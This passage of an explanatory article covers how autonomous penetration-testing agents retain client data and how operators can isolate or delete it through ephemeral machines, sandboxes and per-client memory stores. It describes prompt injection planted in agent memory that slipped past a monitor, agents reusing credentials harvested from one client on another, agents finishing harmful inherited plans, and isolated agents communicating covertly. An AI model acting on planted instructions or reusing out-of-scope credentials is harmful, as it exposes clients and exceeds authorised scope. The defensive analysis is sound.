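# Keeping each engagement's data separate in autonomous security agents, and verifying its deletion

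## What an engagement leaves behind in a security agent

An autonomous security agent is a program in which a large language model operates scanning and hacking tools in a loop, with little human direction. It breaks into computer systems with their owners' permission, as human testers have long done, to find weak points before an attacker does. The organisation that runs the agent (its operator) may use it for one client this month and another the next. Anything the agent stored during the first job remains available to it during the second, unless the operator deletes the data or blocks the agent's access to it.

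An engagement is one piece of authorised work with a fixed client, scope and end date. The usual case is a penetration test, which *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as an authorised simulated attack on a computer system. Red-team exercises, which imitate a particular adversary, and government taskings are also engagements. Nearly all the public evidence comes from commercial testing tools and research systems, so it is hard to know how far it applies to government operations.

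The authority for a security test comes from the rules of engagement. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes them as guidelines and constraints set before the test starts that let the test team carry out defined activities without asking again. That permission covers one client's systems for one period and ends with the job, but the data from the job remains. Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that about 71% of penetration tests under hourly billing fit into a single week, so an agent in steady use could work for dozens of clients in a year.

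### Why the agent needs a memory

A language model on its own takes in one text, the prompt, and returns another. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent calls the model in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model the current state of the job, the model picks an action such as a scan, and the program runs it and puts the result into the next prompt. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program has to send the history again each time.

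That history grows fast. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two consecutive calls early in a job take 10,000 and 11,000 tokens (fragments of words), and two late ones take 40,000 and 41,000. One careless command can push a prompt past its maximum size. In one of their test runs, a tool returned more text than the model could accept, and the session crashed. Even below the limit, models tend to miss information in the middle of a long prompt. This is a serious problem in penetration testing, where a detail from the first reconnaissance may only become useful dozens of steps later.

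Designers respond by compressing the history and saving the important parts elsewhere. CyberStrikeAI, one of the systems in the survey, summarizes old exchanges once it has used 90% of its token allowance, and keeps the details of vulnerabilities in the summaries. EnIGMA moves long command output into a file and gives the model instructions for reading it. Both methods shorten the prompt, but they remove nothing from the operator's systems and increase the number of copies. What follows is mainly about persistent memory, which is anything outside the current prompt that a later run can read.

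### Where one password comes to rest

Suppose an operator's agent tests Hospital A. In a configuration file on one of the hospital's servers, it finds the password an outside maintenance contractor uses to log in remotely. The agent harvested this password rather than being issued it for the test, and the operator cannot cancel it.

When the agent opens the file, the password appears first in the tool output, which is the text the tool returns, and then enters the prompt history. Agents routinely encounter passwords this way. For example, *PentestMCP* (2025), which presents a toolkit that connects language models to standard testing tools, includes a trace of an agent getting into a target machine and then retrieving its account and password files.

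Security agents also leave behind notes, which can include credentials. Tinyctfer, a small agent built on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, is instructed to save leaked credentials immediately, before it tries to exploit anything, and it saves them in plain text files. SickHackShark has a similar rule, and CTFSOLVER uses a dedicated sub-agent to extract usernames, passwords and tokens from web pages. Whether the notes help the agent depends on its design. Peng and colleagues found in the logs that Tinyctfer wrote notes often but read them back in only two cases, once to write a final summary and once when a note led it into a fruitless line of attack. SickHackShark, which includes its notes in every prompt, used them to combine several vulnerabilities into one attack. These were practice challenges, not client networks, but a password in a notes file is equally exposed whether or not the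 agent reads the file.

Agents that aren't built for hacking can also produce such a file. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 20 test tasks built on an ordinary request, such as reading the project's configuration while debugging a connection and saving the key findings. The credentials end up in the agent's notes.

Many agents also keep a vector store, which holds embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a passage of text, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Given a question, the store returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the query's embedding *q* and a stored passage's embedding *v*, *q·v* / (‖*q*‖‖*v*‖), which approaches 1 as the two line up. The formula doesn't include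 the client, so unless the operator partitions the store, a search on "remote access by outside suppliers" will return the Hospital A note if it is the closest match, whoever the agent is working for. A knowledge graph holds similar material as named things and the links between them, such as a contractor's account on a server.

An engagement also leaves data in places less visible to the agent. Downloaded files and scripts sit on the disk of the machine where the agent ran. Monitoring software logs the commands and the model's replies. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company has received every prompt that contained the password, and what remains there depends on its terms. Nie and colleagues note that some agents also improve by fine-tuning on tasks they have solved, which adjusts the numerical weights inside the model. If an operator trained on the Hospital A run, the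 weights could retain a trace of it that can't be looked up like a record.

### PentAGI's memory

PentAGI, an open-source penetration-testing system from a project named VXControl, keeps data in most of these places, and its developers advertise long-term storage of research results and successful approaches as a feature. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an orchestrator agent that takes the goal and directs three specialists, a researcher, a developer and an executor. The executor runs its commands in isolated containers. They all use three layers of memory in one PostgreSQL database.

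According to the documentation of PentAGI's *memory system*, the long-term layer holds embeddings, general security knowledge, and a history of which tools succeeded and with what settings. Working memory holds the goals and state of the current job. Episodic memory holds past commands and their outcomes, and the patterns of success drawn from them are stored in the long-term layer. According to the project's README, in the copy at the software index Ecosyste.ms, the database keeps all commands and outputs, and a memory record contains the original text beside its embedding. The README also describes how the orchestrator queries the vector store for similar tasks before any specialist starts work on a new job. In an installation that serves several clients from one store, that query could return Hospital A's job.

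PentAGI also has a knowledge graph, which is off by default. The page on PentAGI's *knowledge graph* gives the sample query "What tools were effective against similar targets?", and other PentAGI documentation lists learning from past penetration tests among the graph's purposes. Help Net Security reports that the graph requires an OpenAI key to extract entities, even when another provider's model does the testing. An operator who chose a local model to keep client data in-house would therefore apparently be sending some of it to OpenAI once the graph was on.

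PentAGI's developers call the system "Secure & Isolated", which seems fair as a description of how it runs commands. The containers stop a dangerous tool from damaging the operator's machines, but they don't isolate the database, which sits outside them, or the separate stores for logs and analytics.

### Credentials, target knowledge and technique

The agent has kept three kinds of information from Hospital A. The first is credentials, which include passwords, keys and access tokens. The second is knowledge of the target, such as which servers run old software and that this contractor has remote access. The third is general technique, such as knowing that a certain brand of maintenance software tends to leave passwords in its configuration files. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose stored state outlives the task, similarly distinguishes between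 facts, skills and credentials.

The kinds of information an engagement leaves behind stay useful for different lengths of time. A credential works only until the client changes it. Knowledge of the target goes out of date slowly, as the client replaces its equipment. Technique stays useful for years and appears to belong to no client.

Agents do not sort their memories into three separate categories. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent keeps a shared playbook of good experimental methods. One member's preferred methods, which hint at unpublished work, go into the playbook, and the agent later reveals that work to a colleague who asks what the group is doing. A playbook for penetration testing has the same weakness. A lesson about one brand of maintenance software, learned in the same week as the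 hospital job, reveals a good deal about what the hospital runs. Such a lesson is a derived memory, meaning that the agent wrote it from earlier material, and removing the hospital's name from it may not be enough.

### What can go wrong at Company B

A month after the hospital job, Company B hires the same operator. It uses the same maintenance contractor.

The most obvious harm is that one client's data reaches another. The agent searches its memory for the contractor, finds the earlier note, and writes in Company B's report that the contractor's password was exposed at a hospital. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this kind of leak formally. Let *R* be the set of pairs (*s*, *s′*) for which data from source *s* may go to destination *s′*. A leak occurs when an action sends data from *s* to *s′* and the pair is not in *R*. The example is a leak because Hospital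 A's data may not go to Company B. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and retrieves it on the fourth, when a user asks for an operations report.

Searching the report for the hospital's name will catch only some of this. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) counts both repeating a private string and conveying the same information in other words as leaks between tasks or customers. Combining two jobs' records can also reveal a secret that neither set contains. Hospital A's files might show an unusual format for supplier accounts without naming the supplier, while Company B's files might show the same format beside the supplier's name. Together, the files reveal who maintains the hospital's systems. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this kind of inference with 288 synthetic cases. Across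 six memory systems, the risk depended more on how the stored details connected than on which details were stored.

An agent can also reuse an old credential. At Company B, it meets the contractor's login page, remembers a password from the hospital's files and tries it. If the password works, the agent may have entered the contractor's own network, which neither client had the right to give it access to. The test is also no longer valid, because Company B paid to learn what an outsider could do, and an outsider would not have had the hospital's files. Ding and colleagues describe the general problem of cached credentials that grant access long after their owners meant them to lapse.

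It is unclear how often agents do this, because most tests could not detect it. Both *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* and *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) point out that standard benchmarks clear the agent's memory between tasks. An agent that would reuse a password from its last job cannot do so in these tests, so a clean score doesn't show how it would behave for an operator that keeps its memory between jobs.

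The third harm needs an adversary. A security agent reads a lot of text that the other side controls, and someone at Company B, or an intruder already inside its network, could plant text that the agent takes for an instruction (an attack known as prompt injection). The instruction could ask for whatever the agent remembers about other clients, which would put the hospital's password at risk only if the agent still had it. The agent could also save the instruction to memory and follow it later. In an experiment in *ZoneClaw* (2026), an assistant read an outsider's email that posed as an IT notice, saved its claim among its own notes, and in a later session copied outgoing mail to the outsider. A monitor meant to catch such entries examined this one and let it through. *Bad Memory* (2026) tests whether a planted instruction to steal credentials still works after an unrelated session in between.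 Both papers study office and coding assistants, so applying them to an agent that moves between clients is an inference, though a small one.

### What an operator may keep

The strictest policy is to destroy the machine and the agent's memory after each engagement, so that the agent starts the next one with nothing from the last. A milder policy keeps the memory but stores each client's data separately, so that an agent returning to Hospital A a year later still has its map of the network. Others want the agent to carry lessons between clients without the client details, arguing that an agent that has to relearn its skills every month does worse work for everyone. There is also a case for keeping records that the agent can no longer access, since the hospital may later need to know exactly what happened on its servers.

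All of these views rule out carrying the contractor's password into the Company B job. They differ on how much a wiped agent loses, and on whether anyone can separate technique from knowledge of the target reliably enough to keep only the technique. They also differ on whether deletion reaches the summaries, the logs and the provider's copies as well as the original note, and on whether Hospital A could ever check the deletion or has to trust the operator.

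## The case for starting every engagement from nothing

To delete Hospital A's password from a memory like PentAGI's, an operator has to find every copy, along with any lesson that points to the hospital without naming it. Under the strictest policy, the operator avoids this search by creating a machine for each engagement, using that machine to store everything the agent writes, and destroying the machine and its storage when the engagement ends. Engineers call such a machine an ephemeral environment.

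### Why destruction is simpler than selective deletion

At Company B, the agent can repeat, reword or combine only what it can read, so it cannot leak hospital data that no longer exists. Destroying the agent's notes also removes any instructions an intruder planted in them during the hospital job.

Selective deletion gets harder as copies accumulate. Suppose the hospital job left 200 records that contain or reveal something confidential, and the operator's search has a 99% chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Destroying the disk removes all of them, including any the search would have missed.

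The policy also doesn't depend on the model following instructions. An operator could tell its agent never to use one client's data on another client's job, but the agent might ignore the instruction, or an attacker might persuade it to disobey. *Use isolated sessions for agents*, part of AWS's documentation for its agent-hosting service AgentCore Runtime, similarly argues that the boundary around a model's machine stays the same even when the model's behaviour varies from run to run.

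Some evidence suggests that agents are bad at refusing harmful work they inherit. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action. They ran each scenario with a legitimate task, with a direct request for the harmful action, and with only an instruction to continue from a history in which an earlier agent had prepared the action but not executed it. Across four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0–5% of the legitimate tasks and 40–95% of the inherited ones. The inherited history produced 5 to 45 percentage points more harm than the direct request. Wu and colleagues wrote the histories using a model with weakened refusals and placed them directly in the agent's context, so the results don't show what an agent would do with an old note it found in memory. They do suggest that an operator shouldn't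 rely on the agent to refuse a half-finished plan from the previous engagement.

### From approved scope to destroyed storage

To set up an ephemeral environment, the operator turns the scope that the client approved into settings for which addresses the agent may reach, which credentials it receives, and when the job ends. The engagement also needs its own identifier. AgentCore Runtime gives each session ID a dedicated machine, but AWS leaves the operator to track which client each ID belongs to. If the operator's software sent Company B's first request under Hospital A's ID, it would go to the hospital's session.

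Next, the operator starts a fresh machine from a fixed image, which is a saved copy of the operating system and testing tools. The image has to come from a clean build. If an engineer made it by saving a machine already used for a client, every later job would start with that client's leftover data.

The operator then encrypts the machine's storage with a key used only for this engagement. Destroying the key at the end makes any forgotten copy of the disk unreadable, which is called cryptographic erasure. The operator has to arrange this deliberately. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, the service encrypts stored data with keys that AWS owns unless the customer chooses otherwise, and a customer cannot destroy a key it doesn't own.

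Google Cloud blocks network connections by default in its Agent Sandbox, a comparable service, and AWS advises customers to allow only the minimum outbound traffic. In a penetration test, the agent needs to reach the client's approved addresses, the model provider and little else. Restricting its access to these keeps the agent within scope and stops it from saving data to an outside service, where the data would remain after the machine is deleted.

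The agent can then work with fairly few restrictions inside the machine. One danger is that it can also read any credentials there. AWS warns that any code running in one of its machines can obtain the access credentials assigned to that machine. In their experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the model provider's credentials outside the agent's container and used a relay to add them to its requests. They ran every episode in a new container with a read-only system disk and no outside network. A penetration-testing agent couldn't work without an outside network, because it has to reach the client's systems.

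When the work is over, the operator exports the report, revokes the credentials it issued, and destroys the key and the storage. Only the report should be copied from the machine to the operator's own files, and the next client's agent should have no access to it.

In practice, the storage often outlasts the machine. AWS terminates a machine and clears its memory when the customer stops it, after 15 idle minutes, or after eight hours, though the customer can change both time limits. Most penetration tests last for days, so one engagement would normally use several machines, and the notes would have to pass from each to the next. For this, AWS offers a storage directory that remains after the machine is terminated, and a separate memory service for anything the agent should keep longer. The next request to a stopped session restarts it on a new machine with the old directory attached. An operator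 that relied on the machine's shutdown to wipe Hospital A's data would therefore leave behind anything saved in the directory or the memory service.

AWS's *Session management*, which covers the tools that AgentCore supplies to agents, states that AWS terminates each machine and clears its memory, but it also gives a 30-day retention period for session data. An operator would need to find out what that data includes before promising a client that everything had been deleted.

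AWS also sells a version for long-running agents that runs on machines in the customer's own account. *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* warns that its security and encryption arrangements differ from those of the short-lived machines. *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists this version as available in GovCloud, Amazon's region for US government work, where a customer can keep its disks and session data. A government operator could therefore buy such a set-up, but the release notes don't show how any agency runs its security agents.

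### Containers, sandboxed kernels and microVMs

A security agent is risky to host because it runs attack tools and handles files from networks that may already be compromised. If malicious code escaped the agent's environment, how far it could spread would depend on what that environment shares with its host, the physical computer it runs on.

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, disks and network connections. The container has its own view of files and processes, but its programs send their requests, known as system calls, to the shared kernel. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox created as an alternative to this arrangement, point out that a single successful system call can therefore compromise the host.

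gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It runs as an ordinary program on the host and answers the container's system calls itself, making a limited set of calls to the host's kernel when it needs to. An attacker would have to break both kernels, which share no code. The drawback is that a program can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers haven't rebuilt, which could affect some of the more unusual testing tools.

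A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own full kernel. The processor enforces the boundary, and a program called a hypervisor manages the few points where the virtual machine can hand control back to the host. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running microVMs, gives each one a virtual network card, a virtual disk and a keyboard with a single button for resetting it, so an attacker has little to attack.

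All three start quickly compared with a job that lasts days. AWS reported at Firecracker's launch that a default-size microVM started in under 125 milliseconds, and the paper *Firecracker* gives a memory overhead of less than 5 MB for each container. Edera's *Faster Than runc* reports longer times because it measured the start of a whole container on a cluster, though with the software already downloaded. Edera sells its own microVM product. gVisor's own *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up delay to Docker, which launches the container, but the tests used old machines and gVisor's slowest mode.

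| Environment | Shared with the host | Start-up | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Kernel and hardware | 1.0–1.4 seconds (Edera) | Baseline |
| gVisor | Hardware, and the kernel through restricted calls | Mostly Docker's own delay (gVisor) | Small, mostly fixed memory overhead; slower system calls |
| MicroVM | Hardware and hypervisor | Under 125 milliseconds for Firecracker's machine (AWS); 2.0 seconds for a container in Edera's (Edera) | Under 5 MB of memory in Firecracker |

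Providers can cut the wait further by preparing machines in advance. Google Cloud claims that a cluster can hand out 300 sandboxes a second from such a pool, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. A security agent may lose more time while it works than at startup. gVisor's *Production guide* warns that programs that use the network or disk heavily will slow down, while those limited by the processor will barely be affected, and scanning a client's systems is mostly network traffic. A microVM looks like the better choice for this job because its boundary is stronger and scanners can use a full kernel.

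### How PentestGPT starts each episode fresh

PentestGPT is a penetration-testing agent that began as a research tool, published at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, which a person had to steer. Its developers now maintain an autonomous version. According to the copy of the project's README on the code-hosting site GitCode, a supervisor chooses one task at a time and an executor carries it out. Each turn by either of them is an episode, and every episode opens a new conversation with the model, with nothing carried over from the previous one.

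The continuity comes from a small database that stores the tasks, the attempts at them and the resulting observations. It accepts an observation only if the text exactly matches a passage of a tool's output. Before each decision, the supervisor receives the open tasks, the four most recently closed ones, and a selection of observations. The developers acknowledge that older work drops out of this view and that the agent sometimes discovers the same thing again.

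An engagement takes many episodes, so starting each episode fresh does not separate one client from another. Hospital A's password would pass from episode to episode through the database, which is useful while the job lasts. It would also be in the traces, the logs from each episode. PentestGPT's developers say that its traces contain sensitive output from the target, and that they restrict access to these files but don't encrypt them.

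PentestGPT has no internal sandbox, and its developers don't claim that the software confines any of this. The supervisor and the executor both have full access to files and processes, and the developers warn in the README that either may read or alter any stored data and credentials attached to the machine. They rely on the surrounding container or virtual machine for confinement, and they support PentestGPT only in a disposable environment that holds nothing except authorised targets and the credentials it needs to reach its model. It helps a little that an operator can resume a saved run only if the goal, the targets and the other settings match the original exactly. But if the operator left Hospital A's database attached to the machine during Company B's job, the agent could still open it.

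PentestGPT's Docker package, which runs an earlier pipeline from the same project, shows how such storage can outlive a container. Users log in once to Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that drive it, and PentestGPT keeps those logins in volumes, storage areas that Docker manages separately from the container. The normal shutdown command leaves the volumes in place, and a different command deletes them. PentestGPT's developers report in the project's change log that they started a fresh container and found it already logged in to both services.

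These logins belong to the operator, so keeping them reveals nothing about a client. But if the operator attached the same volume to a full-access agent on every job, the agent could leave a file in it at Hospital A and find that file at Company B.

### What survives the teardown

The hosting service stores some copies outside the machine. Google's service can suspend an idle agent by taking a snapshot, a saved copy of its running state, and resume it later in seconds. These snapshots go into storage buckets with their own retention policy, according to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*. A snapshot from the middle of the hospital job could contain the contractor's password, and deleting the machine would not delete the snapshot. A snapshot of a ready machine that has not yet received client data is harmless. The operator's choice of sandbox also matters because these snapshots work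 only with gVisor, not with microVMs, according to Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots*.

A pool of machines prepared in advance carries nothing between clients if the machines are unused, but according to Google Cloud's documentation, the system may also reuse existing sandboxes. An operator would have to make sure that a machine from the hospital job never returned to the pool.

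Machines on the same host can also share cached files and processor hardware. gVisor's *Resource Model* allows several sandboxes to use the same host memory for a file, and its developers don't rule out side channels, which let one program infer another's data from traces such as timing. gVisor does nothing to stop side-channel attacks on the processor, and its developers note that virtual machines give programs similar freedom to use the processor. Such attacks generally need an attacker on the same hardware while the victim is running, so they should matter less to an operator whose jobs never overlap.

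Accelerator memory, the memory on the graphics chips that run language models, is easy to overlook. AWS launched Firecracker without accelerator support, so an operator that hosts its own model may run it on a separate server that handles one client's prompts after another's. Destroying the testing machine does not clear anything on that server. Google's snapshots also cover programs that run on graphics chips, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Agent Sandbox for secure AI agents on Kubernetes*, so a snapshot might preserve some of the data in accelerator memory.

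### Testing the boundaries

Agents may be able to reach one another even when each job has a separate machine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to isolate from one another communicated on a shared message board during an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

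Wu and colleagues looked for such connections in public software for evaluating agents. They examined 14 deployments across 15 code repositories and ran five tests. The clearest result came from mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent that runs its commands in Docker containers. When they started two containers with the unmodified software, Docker put both on the same default network. They set up a small service in the first container and read its output from the second. Three newly generated markers arrived intact, although the containers shared no files. The transfer failed when they switched off the second container's network.

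The same test failed against Harbor, an evaluation tool that creates a separate network for each project. The sending container could read its own marker, but the receiving container's request timed out. Both tools use Docker containers, so the network settings made the difference. For an operator that runs the Hospital A and Company B jobs side by side, giving each engagement its own network matters as much as giving it its own machine.

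Other connections lasted beyond a single run. The scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, gave each attempt's result file a different name but used the same working folder for repeated attempts at a task. When the scoring function was tested, one attempt overwrote another's files. BrowserGym, which tests agents that use web browsers, opened separate browser sessions but connected them to shared applications through shared accounts. Wu and colleagues call this only a possible channel, because they found it by reading the code and the scheduling rules limit which tasks run together. Still, a note saved in a shared account stays there after both machines are gone. A security firm that used one practice website, or one set of test accounts, for all its clients would have the same weakness.

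The transfer test shows that data could cross between the containers, but not that an agent would find the route unaided, because the researchers supplied the first container's address and used no language model. These were evaluation systems, and a commercial operator may configure its network more carefully. But the results fit a warning in gVisor's *Security Model* that an attacker doesn't need to break out of a container if it can reach a vulnerable service over the network. PentAGI's database, which sits outside its containers, is such a service.

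An operator can close most of these gaps by giving each engagement its own network, accounts, output folder and storage, and by destroying them together with the machine. To do that, it needs a list of everything the agent could write to, so it still has to do some searching. But a list of a dozen stores is much easier to check than the thousands of records inside one of them, and for a single short job this remains the safest policy. Hospital A would have to trust the operator to carry it out, and hardware-signed evidence of what software the machine ran would confirm only part of the process. The policy is least attractive for returning clients. If the hospital hired the operator again a year later to check its repairs, the agent would have to map the whole network again.

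## The case for a separate memory for each client

When Hospital A comes back for a second test, it pays for the agent to relearn the hospital's network and retry attacks that failed last time, because the agent's memory was wiped. The operator could avoid this by keeping what the agent learned about the hospital and using it only in the hospital's own tests, not in Company B's.

### Returning clients

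Clients come back when they have fixed the flaws in a report and want the fixes confirmed, or when they have changed their software and want the new version tested. Some firms also sell continuous testing, in which agents test the same application many times a year. Terra Security, one of these firms, argues in *Continual Learning* that without memory, an agent forgets that an application has an unusual login procedure, that a path on a server is a honeypot (a decoy for catching intruders), or that a person has already marked a finding as a false alarm.

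Terra Security says that its agents write memories as they work, and that customers can add, inspect and edit them. It says that one customer's memories are never applied to another, and that its agents don't assume that what they learned about one application holds for another. The company doesn't give figures for how much time the memories save or explain how its software enforces either limit.

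HackerOne, which also runs programmes that pay outside researchers for finding flaws, has stricter rules. It states in *Agentic PTaaS Reasoning and Context* that it keeps a customer's instructions, asset details and source code only until the engagement ends. Its testing agents can't read the vulnerability reports on its wider platform unless the customer supplies one, for instance to have a fix checked. But it also states that findings and past results inform later tests of the same programme. It doesn't specify what form those results take, and a detailed list of old findings could reveal much of what the company discards.

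### From the engagement to the namespace

A namespace is a labelled partition of a memory store, and reads and writes are meant to stay inside it. To separate clients reliably, the operator has to take the label from its own record of who hired it, and the model should have no way to choose the label.

Before the agent starts, the operator's scheduling software records the engagement with its client, scope and end date. When the software starts the agent's machine, it issues a short-lived signed token that identifies the engagement. Altering the token would invalidate the signature.

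To save a note, the agent sends the text and the token to a memory service outside its machine. The service checks the signature, looks up the engagement, finds that the client is Hospital A, and files the note under a path such as /clients/hospital-a/. The request has no field for the client, so the model can't enter the wrong one.

The service repeats the lookup before each search. Let *M* be all the stored memories and *c* the client that the lookup returned. The service ranks only the memories in *M*<sub>*c*</sub> = {*m* ∈ *M* : client(*m*) = *c*} and returns the few closest to the agent's question. During Company B's test, it never compares the hospital's note with the question, so it doesn't return the note even if the two are closely related.

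AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends a similar arrangement. A developer writes a path containing a placeholder, and the memory service fills in the identifier from the current session when the agent calls it. The agent's access role, a set of permissions that AWS checks separately, limits which paths the agent can open. If the agent's software builds the wrong path, AWS refuses the request. AWS also advises customers to set an alarm for attempts to read across namespaces, which would alert the operator to a fault even when AWS had refused the request.

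A flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for adding language models to Java programs, shows why the identifier shouldn't come from outside. According to Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026), some applications put a user-supplied conversation identifier into the search filter. An attacker could add filter logic to the identifier and read other users' histories, including secrets and credentials. A security agent that let its model supply the identifier would run a similar risk, because the model reads text from Company B's servers and could copy hostile text into the identifier.

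Sorting memories and letting the model pick the relevant ones gives much weaker protection. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) tested this on six models, with a user's memories divided by subject. Fixed divisions reduced leakage between subjects by 5.7% on average, and divisions that changed with the material reduced it by 8.8%. The method apparently left the memories in the prompt, where the model could still use them.

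### One forgotten filter

Suppose the operator keeps every client's notes in one vector store, and its software adds the condition "client = Company B" to each search. An engineer then adds a feature that, like PentAGI's, looks up similar past tasks before the agent plans its work, but leaves the condition out of that search. Early in Company B's test, the agent searches for the maintenance contractor. The store ranks notes from all clients, the hospital's note comes first, and the contractor's password enters the prompt. The search raises no error, so the operator may not notice until the hospital appears in Company B's report.

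A mistake made when saving a memory can also expose one client's data to another. Hindsight's *Per-User Memory for AI Products* describes a customer-support product that tagged each memory with a customer's name. The software once saved a memory without the tag, and because searches included untagged memories by default, one customer's contract terms appeared in another's session. Hindsight, which sells agent memory, doesn't identify the product, so the story is hard to verify. Spring's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) describes a comparable fault in its Spring AI toolkit, which supplied a default conversation identifier when a developer didn't set one. This could expose one user's data to another. Spring removed the default, so a program that omits the identifier now stops with an error.

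An operator can get the same behaviour from PostgreSQL, the database that PentAGI uses. The operator attaches a rule for individual rows to the table of notes, and PostgreSQL applies it to every query, so the engineer's omission does no harm. A rule can also reject a new note that has no client label. The software still has to specify which client it is serving. PostgreSQL's administrators can bypass the rules, and so can the account that owns the table unless the operator changes a setting. The rules might therefore not restrict an agent that logs in with the owner's account.

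If each client has a separate store, a search that doesn't name a store will fail. But a search that names the hospital's store during Company B's test will still succeed if the agent's account can open every store. To prevent that, the operator can encrypt each store with its own key and give the agent on Company B's job a role that can open only Company B's store and use only that store's key.

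| Design | The software omits the client | The software names Hospital A during Company B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter in a shared store | The search covers every client's notes | The hospital's notes appear |
| Database row rules | The search returns nothing, if the rule denies access by default | The hospital's notes appear |
| Separate stores | The search fails | The hospital's notes appear, if the account can open all stores |
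| Separate stores, keys and roles | The search fails | The system refuses access |

Separate stores with separate keys and roles are the only design here that stops both mistakes. The operator could still assign the wrong role when it starts the job, but it assigns the role once per engagement, while the agent may search its memory thousands of times. A second person can also check the assignment.

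The usual objection to separate stores is cost. Hindsight points out that a product with ten thousand users can't easily run ten thousand databases, and instead divides a single system into partitions it calls banks. Every search has to name one bank, so a forgotten filter would not expose another client's data, though a bug in Hindsight's own software still could. A penetration-testing firm has far fewer clients than a consumer product has users, so it can probably afford a separate store for each client.

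The operator can test whichever design it chooses. Hindsight suggests saving a distinctive fact as one customer, searching for it as another, and rejecting any software update that lets the search return a result. It also suggests giving two customers records that contain the same names. This second test matters for a security agent with a knowledge graph, because the graph could merge a contractor in Hospital A's records with a contractor of the same name in Company B's, creating a link between the two clients that neither set of records contained.

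### Evidence from shared memories

The most detailed experiment on this problem, *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines agents that misapply one user's habits to another user. The researchers tested two research systems running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about patient records and stores past questions with their solutions for reuse. The researchers ran it on two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR simulates an office chat workspace in which the agent sees everyone's earlier conversations.

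Researchers wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user but wrong for others. In one example, a user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent later applies that meaning for someone who wants the calendar year. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks that the agent completed correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. The convention changed the result in 60% of runs on MIMIC-III, 71% on eICU and 57% in the chat workspace.

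These rates don't measure leaked secrets, or how often shared memory causes errors in everyday use, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose related tasks. Hughes's *57-71% of AI agents leak data between users. Here's what to do* presents a version of the figures as the result of a survey of eight commercial agent products, including Claude Code and Codex, and attributes the survey to the memory company Mem0. Yang and colleagues report the same range, but they tested none of those products.

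The experiment is still relevant to security work because Terra Security's agents store this kind of convention when a customer marks a finding as a false alarm. Hospital A might tell the agent to ignore a certain warning because another device blocks the attack. If the agent ignored the same warning at Company B, it could miss a real flaw. Company B would probably never know, since nearly all the experiment's failures on the eICU data were confident wrong answers.

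Yang and colleagues also tried using a language model to rewrite each record without the user's conventions before adding it to the shared memory, discarding any record that couldn't be rewritten this way. Errors in the chat workspace fell from 57% to 6%. On the patient databases, they fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the saved solutions contained code that still followed the original user's convention. Penetration-testing agents save scripts too. An operator could remove the hospital's name from the notes but leave its network layout in a script, whereas a separate store keeps both away from Company B.

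*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites MemLeak, a study by Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues of leaks between users of an agent memory that serves several customers. This is closer to the leak between Hospital A and Company B. An operator could try to stop such a leak by partitioning the memory, by filtering each search by owner, or by checking the retrieved text before the model receives it. Partitions and filters depend on each memory being labelled with the correct owner. A check on the retrieved text has to recognise the hospital's information, which is easy if the text names the hospital but hard if it only describes the hospital's network.

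Where the operator checks for leaks also matters. An operator that inspected only Company B's final report would miss a password that the agent had already typed into a login page. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Al Mallah and Badu-Marfo, 2026) warns that sensitive data also moves through messages between agents, shared memory and tool inputs, which an audit of the output doesn't cover.

Partitions also limit the data an attacker can get by sending requests to the agent. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tests whether someone who can only send text to an agent can make it reveal stored interactions with other users. Carefully written requests succeeded against both agents in the study. An intruder at Company B might plant such a request through prompt injection. If the agent had access only to Company B's store, the request couldn't retrieve the hospital's notes, though it could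 still expose Company B's.

Agents that share one memory among several people have so far done poorly at controlling who learns what. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, found that methods based on retrieval or external memory still leaked unauthorised or deleted information. Putting the whole history into the prompt often gave better control but used a lot of tokens.

### Summaries, shared tools and administrators

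A partition controls where a note is stored, but the note's contents can still leave in another form, such as a summary. Suppose the operator runs a weekly program that has access to every partition and summarizes recent findings for its staff. If the program saves the summary in a shared namespace, any agent can read about the hospital there. The simplest precaution is to run a separate summary for each client, using that client's role, and save it in that client's store.

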